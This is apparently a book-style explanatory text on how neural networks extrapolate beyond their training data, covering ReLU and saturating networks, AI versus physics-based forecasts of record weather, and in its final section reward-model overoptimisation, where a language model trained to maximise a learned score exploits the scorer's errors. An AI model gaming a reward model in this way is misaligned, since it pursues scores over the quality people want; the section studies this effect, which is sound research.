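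The failures were concentrated in visual perception tasks, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less on these tasks than on tasks with text and symbols.

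## What a network outputs far outside its training data

When an input is far enough from the training data, no training example constrains the network's output. The output then depends largely on the network's activation functions, its layers and how the designer encoded the inputs.

### Straight lines beyond the last bend

The output of a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer has a limited number of bends, and beyond the last one it is a straight line because no unit switches on or off again. A deeper network with many inputs also becomes linear far enough along any straight path through its input space. The weighted sum in each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate along the path, so it crosses zero at most once. After the last crossing, the first layer's outputs also change at constant rates, so the same argument applies to the second layer and then to each later one.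 *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions, is linear on each, and that every ray from the origin eventually stays inside one of them.

In practice, the outputs of trained ReLU networks become nearly linear close to the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fitted straight lines to these outputs just outside the training range, along directions away from the origin. In every case, the line explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, the gap between the slope and its final value shrinks at least as fast as the inverse of the distance from the origin.

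Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, use the example of a network that has learned y = x² from values of x between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at the edge is 6. If the network continues at that slope, it computes

9 + 6 × (x − 3) = 6x − 9

which gives 51 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. The error is (x − 3)², so it grows from 49 at x = 10 to 9,409 at x = 100.

A decision tree does worse. If its last box covers x from 2.9 to 3, it predicts the average outcome in that box, 8.7, for every larger x. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes replacing the constant in each box with a model that can follow a local trend and reports more uncertainty further from the data.

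When a network chooses between classes, linear growth produces unwarranted confidence, as it did for the loan applicant who earned a million and owed five. If the scores for two classes differ by 1, the network is 73% confident in the higher-scoring class. If that gap grows in proportion to distance, then ten times further out it is 10, and the confidence is 99.995%. Hein and colleagues proved that in almost every direction a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 100%, under a mild condition on its slopes. Dividing all the scores by a fixed temperature above 1 doesn't prevent this, because the network still reaches the same confidence further out.

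### Activation functions that level off

Logistic and tanh units approach fixed values as their inputs grow in magnitude. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, proved that one-input networks of such units approach a constant exponentially fast. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proved that tanh networks of any depth extrapolate as constants and ReLU networks as straight lines, so neither can continue a repeating pattern.

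A network's output can level off at a constant far from its value at the edge of the training data. When Rocha and colleagues trained a network of logistic units on the x² task, its output kept rising past 9 and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. This happened because the units reached their limits at different points.

They also tested GELU, a smooth version of ReLU common in transformers. A single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens on the other, but the network's output grew on both sides because some units grew to the left and others to the right. At x = 200 and x = −200, the network gave about 1,100 and 1,180, while the right answer was 40,000.

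Which behaviour gives smaller errors depends on the task. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) describes networks trained on two years of settlement data from a soil layer, then used to predict settlement up to year ten. All fitted the training data to within about 2 to 3 mm. The ReLU network's typical error up to year ten was 104 mm, compared with 32 mm for the tanh and logistic networks. Settlement slows over time, so the tanh and logistic curves were closer to the truth because they levelled off, although they did so too early. On the x² task, the ReLU network was closer.

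Layer normalisation also stops the growth. It subtracts the mean of a layer's signals and divides by their standard deviation, so signals of 1, 2 and 3 and signals of 100, 200 and 300 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied extremely wide networks and averaged their outputs over random starting weights. Without normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. Normalising a single layer, anywhere in the network, keeps the average output within a finite bound for any training set.

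Ziomek and colleagues trained ordinary-sized networks on proteins with a small surface area and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation in a structural measurement, compared with 31% for a network without it and 27% for XGBoost. On small proteins, all the methods explained about 60%. They caution that bounded outputs are not always correct, since some trends continue beyond the training data.

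### When a straight line is the right answer

ReLU networks can extrapolate correctly if the true relation is linear. Xu and colleagues proved this for very wide networks with one hidden layer and enough training data, provided the data cover every direction from the origin. Suppose a bank subtracts the average from income and from debt, so that the average applicant sits at the origin. If nobody in its records has both a high income and high debts, a whole range of directions is missing, and the network may go wrong there even if the true relation is a weighted sum of income and debt. A linear model doesn't need data from those directions, because the other applicants are enough to determine both weights. In experiments, the networks' errors were much larger when the training data left out some directions.

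For nonlinear problems, a designer can build the nonlinear part into the architecture, so that the network only has to learn the linear part. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with shortest routes. A standard method repeatedly updates the distance to each town u from its neighbours v:

distance to u = minimum over v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

Suppose a graph neural network is trained to find the shortest route between two places. If the route through one neighbouring place is 4 + 3 = 7 km and the route through another is 2 + 6 = 8 km, the answer is 7 km. The graph neural network applies the same small network to every road and then combines the results. If it combines them by taking the minimum, the small network only has to learn addition, which continues correctly to longer roads. If it sums them instead, the small network has to learn a nonlinear function. In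 tests on unfamiliar road lengths and larger graphs, the version that takes the minimum extrapolated much better.

Changing how the inputs are encoded can help a network extrapolate. Networks that received the masses, positions and velocities of objects in space predicted their motion poorly for masses and distances outside the training data. They extrapolated better when they also received the gravitational pull between each pair of objects. The pulls were calculated from the original inputs, so they added no information, but the networks now only had to add them up.

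In a more extreme example, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained the same network design to predict sin x for x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. The error was 155.9% when the input was x and 0.3% when the inputs were sin x and cos x, although both versions fitted the training range equally well. The second encoding repeats every 2π, so the test inputs cover the same values as the training inputs. It also includes the answer, sin x, as one of its inputs. The experiment therefore shows how much an encoding can contribute, but it doesn't show that a network can discover the right one.

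A network can extrapolate badly even when its inputs are suitably encoded. Taking logarithms turns y = x² into log y = 2 log x, a straight line. Aguilar and colleagues trained several models on noisy examples with x between 1 and 2 and tested them on x between 2 and 10. A straight line fitted to the logarithms had an error of 3.2%, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%. TabPFN, the pretrained tabular model, had an error of 85.4% because its predictions stayed within the range of the training outcomes.

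The training data may not reveal which encoding is right. The polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

differs from sin x by at most 0.007 between −π and π. At 2π, sin x is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9. Aguilar and colleagues proved a limit on how well any method can tell two such candidates apart. With 100 examples spread at random over the range, and errors in the outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.1, any method would identify at least one of the two curves correctly no more than 53% of the time. Examples just outside the range are more useful, because the curves are already 0.095 apart at x = 4.

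### Drifting towards the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the outputs of networks with many inputs often moved towards the best constant guess as the inputs became less like the training data. This guess is the single output that would give the lowest training loss if used for every input. With squared error, it is the mean outcome. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes.

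The researchers trained networks on eight data sets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, pictures of household objects, two collections of living and non-living things, skin lesions, faces labelled by age, and Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches, clip art, skin lesions of patients from other countries, blurred faces, and reviews by other customers. The researchers measured how unfamiliar each set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the networks' outputs usually came to the constant guess. This held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

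One loss trained the network to predict both a value and its uncertainty. The predicted uncertainty rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking to zero. The Amazon result is weaker evidence because the researchers kept only reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model may be less confident about those anyway.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to signals that shrink as they pass through the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming signals by weights and adds constants. After training, the weights respond mainly to a few combinations of signals that are common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs contain less of these combinations, so their signals weaken at each layer until the constants dominate the output. In the networks they examined, the constants alone produced something close to the best guess possible without seeing the input.

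Suppose a bank's network predicts the cost of a loan, and its constants alone give the average cost, 14. A familiar applicant's record adds 8, so the network predicts 22. If an unfamiliar record would also add 8 but loses half its strength at each of three layers, it adds only 1, and the network predicts 15.

The drift did not occur when unfamiliar inputs strengthened the signals. Adversarially altered digits produced stronger signals than ordinary ones and moved the outputs away from the constant guess. Scattered noise on photographs of faces did the same, but blurring did not. The network estimated higher ages for noisier faces, and the researchers suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

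### Making a model abstain

Kang and colleagues used the drift to make a model more cautious. It could name one of ten equally common classes or abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering therefore pays only if the model is more than 80% likely to be right. The network learned to predict the reward for each option, and the model chose the option with the highest prediction. The average reward for naming any particular class is

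0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

while abstaining always earns 0. If the predictions drift towards these averages, the model abstains.

On four image data sets, the reward-predicting model abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. The two models earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting model's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. Kang and colleagues do not present their method as the best available.

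The constant guess that a network drifts towards is cautious only if the designer chooses a suitable loss. If 95% of a bank's past borrowers repaid, the estimates of a network trained to predict repayment would drift towards 95% for unfamiliar applicants, and the bank would approve them. The drift also removes any tradeoff between factors, because the estimate hardly depends on an applicant's income or debt.

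### Larger inputs and stranger inputs

The straight lines and the drift come from different kinds of distance from the training data. The proofs about ReLU networks cover inputs that grow without limit in one direction. Blurring or rotating an image, as in the drift experiments, makes it look less like the training images but keeps each pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images because of this limit.

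Both can happen in the same network. The unfamiliar loan record above added 1 to the estimate. If every number in it were 1,000 times larger, a ReLU network without normalisation would add roughly 1,000 instead, making the estimate about 1,014. Normalised layers would prevent that growth, but they don't fully explain the drift, because Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinking signals in networks with and without normalisation.

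Some networks level off far from the best constant guess. For x² between −3 and 3, that guess is the mean, 3, but the network of logistic units levelled off near 20 and 23.

### Whether correct extrapolation requires the exact rule

Rocha and colleagues argue that both behaviours occur because the network does not compute the rule that produced the data. They consider the drift more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than a rapidly growing one. Their central claim is that a model generalises outside its training data only if what it computes has the same structure as the true rule.

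To extrapolate correctly, a network must be able to represent the rule exactly, and the training data must determine which of the functions it can represent is the right one. A ReLU network trained on |x| on both sides of zero meets both conditions, and it extrapolates with almost no error. Such a network can also represent a zigzag with 50 teeth, but if the training data contain only three of them, it has no way to learn the other 47.

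The claim is persuasive for predictions that must stay accurate at any distance, because even a slope that is wrong by 0.01 leads to an error of 10 after 1,000 units. It is too strong as a general statement about generalisation, because the protein networks explained half of the variation outside their training range without computing an exact law. Rocha and colleagues argue that only exact agreement under shifts chosen by an adversary would refute them, not high accuracy on a particular test. Read that way, the claim is nearly true by definition, since a model that is exactly right everywhere must compute the right function.

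One experiment shows why a test point's distance from the training data is a poor guide to whether a model can predict the value there. The target was sin(x² + y²), and the test points were further from the origin than the training points. Because the function repeats whenever x² + y² grows by 2π, the training data already contained the answers for 56.3% of the test points. Those points were on average further from the training data than the rest. A group of neural networks failed about equally on both kinds of point, but a program that searched for formulas found the exact rule and made almost no error on that 56.3%.

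The program could do this because its list of permitted operations included the sine function. When the researchers removed the sine function, the program returned a wrong formula that still clearly outperformed its rivals, and only the poor fit to the training data showed that the formula was wrong. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that people also supplied the structure that made extrapolation exact in the successful neural architectures.

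A smooth extrapolation is not necessarily correct. On the x² task, the ReLU network's extrapolation is smoother than the true function because its slope stays at 6, while the slope of x² keeps rising and reaches 20 at x = 10. An engineer could use the network's last slope to predict its output of 51 at that point, but would need to know the rule to see that the correct answer is 100.

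## Forecasting record-breaking weather with learned and physics-based models

Scientists know most of the rules that govern the atmosphere, so learned weather models can be compared with strong models built from explicit equations. Weather depends on many interacting variables, and every year it breaks local records set during the decades a model was trained on. Few other problems with many factors allow such a direct comparison between learned and hand-built solutions.

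A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid, uses equations to calculate how each cell changes over a short time, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. It is not a rule-based system like MYCIN, because it does not match cases against a list of conditions. Its equations relate continuous quantities that can offset one another. In a tropical cyclone, for example, the inward pull of low pressure roughly balances two outward forces:

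g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is the strength of gravity, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed, and f reflects the Earth's rotation at the storm's latitude. If r is 50 km and f is 0.00005 per second, a wind of 40 metres per second needs an inward pull of 0.032 + 0.002 = 0.034 metres per second squared. A wind of 80 metres per second needs 0.128 + 0.004 = 0.132, almost four times as much. The same equation applies to a storm stronger than any on record.

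Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network receives the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six or twelve hours later. This prediction then becomes the input for the next step. Once trained, the network runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model.

### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

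Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a network could learn how very strong cyclones behave from weaker ones. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that predicts 20 atmospheric variables. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted from the training data every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly the storms of Categories 3 to 5.

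They made five training sets and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights. They then tested the 25 networks on the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, counting a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 was below 970 hPa.

| Training data, 1979–2015 | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, strong storms kept | About as good as with complete data |
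| Strong storms removed everywhere | Storms stalled or weakened |
| Strong storms removed in the western Pacific | Storms there still intensified |
| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic | Storms there still intensified |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h within 24 hours. The networks trained on the complete data, and those trained with a random quarter of it removed, forecast this increase about a day late, but almost all of their forecasts reached Category 5. Every forecast by the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster using these networks would have expected a Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

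The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began while the storm was fairly weak, the networks trained without strong storms predicted some strengthening on the first day, but this slowed sharply near 988 hPa. If the storm was already stronger than that, they predicted it would weaken. Their forecasts moved back towards intensities seen in training, much as other networks' outputs move towards a constant value on unfamiliar inputs.

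These networks' training data still included pressures below 988 hPa, from deep storms outside the tropics. Those storms have a different source of energy from tropical cyclones, and their winds are less closely related to their pressure. The data therefore lacked the combination of low pressure with the other features of a tropical cyclone. Other networks were trained on data that excluded strong storms only in the western Pacific, so strong cyclones in another ocean still provided that combination. These networks forecast three of the 13 western Pacific test storms about as well as networks trained on complete data.

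Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed the balance of forces in the equation above. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, the forecasts violated it whether or not the network had trained on strong storms, so the violation does not explain why only one group of networks failed. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the failure, because both groups did about equally well on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the Category 5 storms.

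The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme event. The researchers expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way. Testing this by training 25 copies of a newer model would have cost much more.

### Forecasts of heat, cold and wind records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested finished models on many more events. For each land location and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. The weather in 2020 broke these records in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Many of these cases belong to the same event, because a single heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring grid points.

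The researchers compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across all weather in 2020, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length, and the difference was largest in short-range forecasts. The AI models also predicted too few records, while HRES predicted about the right number.

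The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, mainly because the forecasts fell further short. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less, and its error on cold records hardly depended on the margin. The results for 2018 were similar.

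The size of the shortfall seems to depend on how developers train a model. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) measured how steeply the shortfall grew as events became more extreme. For AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, the slope was close to zero in heat events such as the Pacific Northwest heatwave. In five-day forecasts of cold events such as the Texas freeze, the slope was between about 0.34 and 0.56 for all the models. Differences between models followed their training methods more closely than their network designs. These are only a few events, but they are evidence against a fixed cap that applies to every learned model.

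### Why a good average misses records

In October 2026, two groups of researchers argued that the comparison with HRES was unfair. GraphCast and similar models are trained to minimize squared error, so they predict the conditional mean, the average of the possible outcomes, which is usually less extreme than the weather that follows.

Suppose the temperature two days from now is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 °C. The best mean forecast is 40°, and over many such days its errors cancel out. Suppose also that the local record is 41° and a researcher keeps only the days that broke it. The temperature on those days was 42° or 44°, so the forecast was too low by 3° on average. On days that broke the record by more than 2°, it was too low by 4°. The shortfall grows with the margin even though no better mean forecast exists. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues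 (2026) proved that selecting extreme outcomes has this effect on any ideal mean forecast, as long as both more and less extreme outcomes were possible.

Selection affects HRES too, so this argument alone does not explain why HRES did better. HRES simulates one possible future, and its forecasts do not shrink towards the average. Suppose that actual and simulated temperatures both follow bell curves with the same spread, and that their correlation is 0.9. When the actual temperature is 10° above normal, the simulation is 9° above normal on average. The mean forecast based on that simulation reduces every departure from normal by a tenth, so it averages 8.1° above normal and falls short by 1.9° instead of 1°. Yet it contains the same information as the simulation, and its squared error over all days is 5% lower.

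In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in real forecasts. They compared HRES with the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of physics-based simulations that start from slightly different conditions. On days with record heat, HRES predicted higher temperatures than this average more than 80% of the time and had much smaller errors. Averaging can therefore make forecasts look poor on record days even when they all come from physical equations.

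Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They ran an additional test on only the cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not the record occurred. This avoids selecting cases by outcome, and HRES still had smaller errors. But the test used ECMWF's own estimates as its reference for the true weather, and this choice mattered a great deal.

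### Scoring the chance of a record

Newer AI models also produce ensembles, so researchers can compare them with physics-based ensembles without reducing either to a single number. The share of an ensemble's members above the record is its estimate of the probability that the record will be broken. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the record is broken and 0 otherwise. A forecast that gives a record a 20% chance scores 0.64 if the record is broken and 0.04 if it is not.

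The Brier score ignores how far the temperature rises above the record. The threshold-weighted score takes this into account by adding up the Brier scores for every temperature above the record, u:

score = ∫ from u to ∞ of [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, x is the actual temperature, and 1(x ≤ z) is 1 if x ≤ z and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the record is 40° and the day's high will be either 42°, with a 20% chance, or 39°. An accurate forecast gives a 20% chance of exceeding any given temperature between 40° and 42°. Over these two degrees, it scores 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 if the high is 42° and 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 if it is 39°. The table compares this forecast with two that each give a single temperature.

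| Forecast | Score on a 42° day | Score on a 39° day | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 42°, 80% chance of 39° | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Always 42° | 0 | 2 | 1.60 |
| Always 39.6° (the mean) | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |

The accurate probabilities get the best average score. A test restricted to record days would favour the forecaster who always predicts 42° and raises a false alarm on four days out of five. Statisticians call a score proper if no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities. The threshold-weighted score is proper because it counts every day and the threshold is set in advance.

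### Ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues used such scores to compare two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They studied temperatures over land in 2022. In three-day forecasts of record heat, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 24% and GenCast by 21%. The AI ensembles also did better on the threshold-weighted score, and they outperformed the physics-based ensemble at every forecast length from 12 hours to five days.

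Between 39% and 45% of the observed heat records, depending on the forecast length, were above the forecasts of all 50 members of the physics-based ensemble. For the 64 members of WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. Four and a half days before the heatwave of July 2022, GenCast and the physics-based ensemble gave similar forecasts for London. The physics-based ensemble then narrowed around temperatures that were too low, and 12 hours ahead, all of its members were below the temperature that London reached. GenCast still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

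Much of this gap arose because the physics-based ensemble's spread was too narrow. A standard statistical correction adjusts the ensemble's mean and spread at each location, based on forecasts from earlier years. With this correction, the ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of records, about as few as WeatherNext 2. But it then predicted records too often, with only 72 occurring for every 100 it forecast, compared with 97 for WeatherNext 2 and 148 for the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. The correction improved its Brier score for records by 14%, but the AI ensembles were still better, so their advantage did not come only from a wider spread.

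### Deeper records, cold and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one on forecasts of heat, cold and wind in 2022, made two to ten days ahead. They also moved the threshold beyond the old record, in steps based on how much a month's extreme usually varies from year to year at each location. With the threshold at the record itself, the AI models' threshold-weighted scores for two-day forecasts were 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. At ten days, the leads shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

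For heat, the AI models' lead in two-day forecasts grew to between 55% and 62% when the threshold was two steps beyond the record. Only 28 cases were that extreme. The physics-based ensemble had predicted about eight times as many, so most of the AI models' improvement came from fewer false alarms. In those 28 cases, the whole WeatherNext 2 forecast was 18% worse than the physics-based one. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it is weaker evidence of extrapolation than accurately forecasting an unprecedented heatwave.

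The cold results provide better evidence. In the 203 cases two steps beyond the record, all four AI models improved on the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted score was about half the ensemble's in two-day forecasts.

The AI models did less well on wind. Three of them were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble in two-day forecasts of records, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts two steps beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and another model, U-Cast, were about 5% worse than the ensemble. ArchesWeatherGen was the only AI model that was better than the ensemble at every forecast length and threshold.

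### Two versions of the weather

Researchers cannot measure the weather at every grid point, so they compare forecasts with an estimate. One option is ERA5, which has grid cells about 31 km wide. The other is the HRES analysis, which has cells about 9 km wide. It is ECMWF's estimate of current conditions and the starting point for each new HRES forecast. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of judging each model against its own kind of data, ERA5 for the AI models and the HRES analysis for HRES.

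Van Velthoven and colleagues instead compared all the models against one reference dataset and then against the other, using a coarser grid than the original study. The table gives root-mean-square errors in two-day forecasts of records in 2020, in degrees for heat and metres per second for wind. For every column, they used ERA5 to decide which cases counted as records.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES analysis |
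|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES was the worst model when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against its own analysis, with the same forecasts and the same selected cases. The ranking also reversed on cases where both HRES and an AI model had forecast a heat record, so selecting cases by outcome cannot explain the reversal. For wind, HRES had the smallest errors on observed records whichever reference was used. The evidence against AI forecasts of record-breaking weather is therefore stronger for wind than for heat.

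The choice of reference data also affects the newer results. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost most of their advantage on records, and at some forecast lengths they did worse than the physics-based ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the opposite for models trained only on ERA5. When the HRES analysis was the reference, three of their four ensembles lost their lead at the heat record itself but generally regained it further above the record.

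Weather station measurements are a more independent check than grid data. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% in three-day forecasts and by 19% in three-and-a-half-day forecasts. But 50% to 52% of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. So both kinds of model miss far more records at individual stations than in the grid data, partly because a grid cell averages over a large area.

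### Local records and new kinds of storm

The October studies do not overturn the cyclone experiment. Sun and colleagues compared networks that had the same design and loss function, using the same storms and reference data. Averaging and the selection of strong storms would have weakened the forecasts of all the networks, so they cannot explain why only the networks trained without strong storms forecast that a growing storm would stall. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. Neither October study retrained an ensemble model without the strongest events, so it is unknown whether training on probabilities would prevent the failure seen in the cyclone experiment.

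The two sets of results are compatible, because a local record need not be new to a model trained on the whole world. A temperature of 40°C was unprecedented in London but common in many other places. A model may be able to forecast record heat in one city by learning from heat elsewhere, just as a network could forecast Atlantic cyclones after training on Pacific ones. GraphCast's accurate forecast of the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which Zhang and colleagues mention, may have a similar explanation. A cyclone stronger than any in the training data, in any ocean, is a harder test.

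If the training data contain no such storms, giving rare events more weight in the loss function cannot help. Sun and colleagues suggest simulating the storms with physics-based models and adding the results to the training data. Developers can also build physical equations into a learned model, as in NeuralGCM. In tests by Wessel and colleagues, NeuralGCM beat the physics-based ensemble at most heat thresholds, but its advantage on records was not statistically significant.

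### Cyclone paths and cyclone strength

AI models now forecast the paths of cyclones very well. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), its WeatherNext model can give an extra day of warning. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 with the physics-based ensemble on 41 storms from 2025 in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). For about 90% of the storms, the AI ensemble gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went. A storm's path depends largely on the surrounding winds, which are seldom extreme, so accurate path forecasts are weak evidence that the models can extrapolate.

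Learned models are still weak at forecasting storm strength. In the same study, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated peak winds in short and medium-range forecasts, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark that used storms from 2023, also found that AI models needed further processing or special training to produce realistic intensities.

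The training data may partly explain why the two AI models predicted cyclones that were too weak. ERA5 itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the models' predicted strengths were close to those in ERA5, even though both models had trained further on the HRES analysis. A model can therefore predict storms that are too weak by reproducing its training data accurately.

Chalumeau and colleagues also tested whether the AI models related wind to pressure correctly, separately from whether they predicted storms that were too weak. They ranked the predicted storms by wind and by pressure and compared the two rankings. The correlation was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the HRES analysis. The models' storms were too weak, but those with lower pressure had stronger winds to about the right degree, so the models had learned a graded relation between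 the two variables.

Errors of scale can be fairly easy to correct. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) added a simple correction to a version of AIFS in *AIFS-TC*. The corrected forecasts of storms' maximum wind and minimum pressure were competitive with the best operational ones from 12 hours to seven days ahead. This suggests that the original forecasts already contained much of the information needed to estimate a storm's strength, even though they greatly underestimated it.

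## Maximising a learned score, and the argument over fragile values

A weather model's errors matter only for the weather that occurs. The broker who sent a bank thousands of versions of one application instead searched for the version that a learned model scored highest. Developers do something similar when they train a language model to write answers that a reward model, a network trained to score outputs as human judges would, scores highly. The reward model's errors then affect which answers the language model learns to give.

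### Selecting for value and for error

Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an error, and a program has access only to the score. A high score may come from a high value, a large error or both. How much of it comes from value depends on how common large errors are.

In this example, values are whole numbers, and each extra point is ten times rarer, so 90% of options are worth 0, 9% are worth 1, 0.9% are worth 2, and so on. The average value is 0.11. Suppose first that errors follow the same pattern, independently of value. These errors are thin-tailed, because large ones quickly become extremely rare. An option that scores 2 can have a value of 0, 1 or 2, with an error of 2, 1 or 0. All three cases are equally likely, so the average value of these options is 1. By the same reasoning, the average value at any score is half that score.

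Now suppose that the probability of an error of size x is proportional to 1 / (x + 1)³. These errors are heavy-tailed. An error of 9 is 1,000 times rarer than no error, instead of a billion times. The relative probabilities of the three ways to score 2 become

value 0, error 2: 1 × 1/27 = 0.037
value 1, error 1: 1/10 × 1/8 = 0.0125
value 2, error 0: 1/100 × 1 = 0.01

and the average value is (0.0125 + 2 × 0.01) / 0.0595 = 0.55.

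| Score | Average value, thin-tailed errors | Average value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.11 |

With thin-tailed errors, options with higher scores are always better on average, but their average value is only half their score. With heavy-tailed errors, the average value peaks at a score of 2 and then falls back to that of an option picked at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for errors that are independent of value.

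Selection can do worse than a random pick if the errors favour bad options. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.88 here because C is so rare. If a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, average quality rises from 0.74 with one answer to 0.84 with four, since A usually beats B. With 100 answers, C appears 87% of the time and wins whenever it does, so average quality falls to 0.47. The scorer has not changed and is still accurate on typical answers.

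### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its scores as true quality and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked how the large model scored them.

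They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the KL divergence,

KL = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

where P(y) is the probability of answer y after optimisation and Q(y) is its probability before. For best-of-n sampling, this works out at log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 10 for 60,000.

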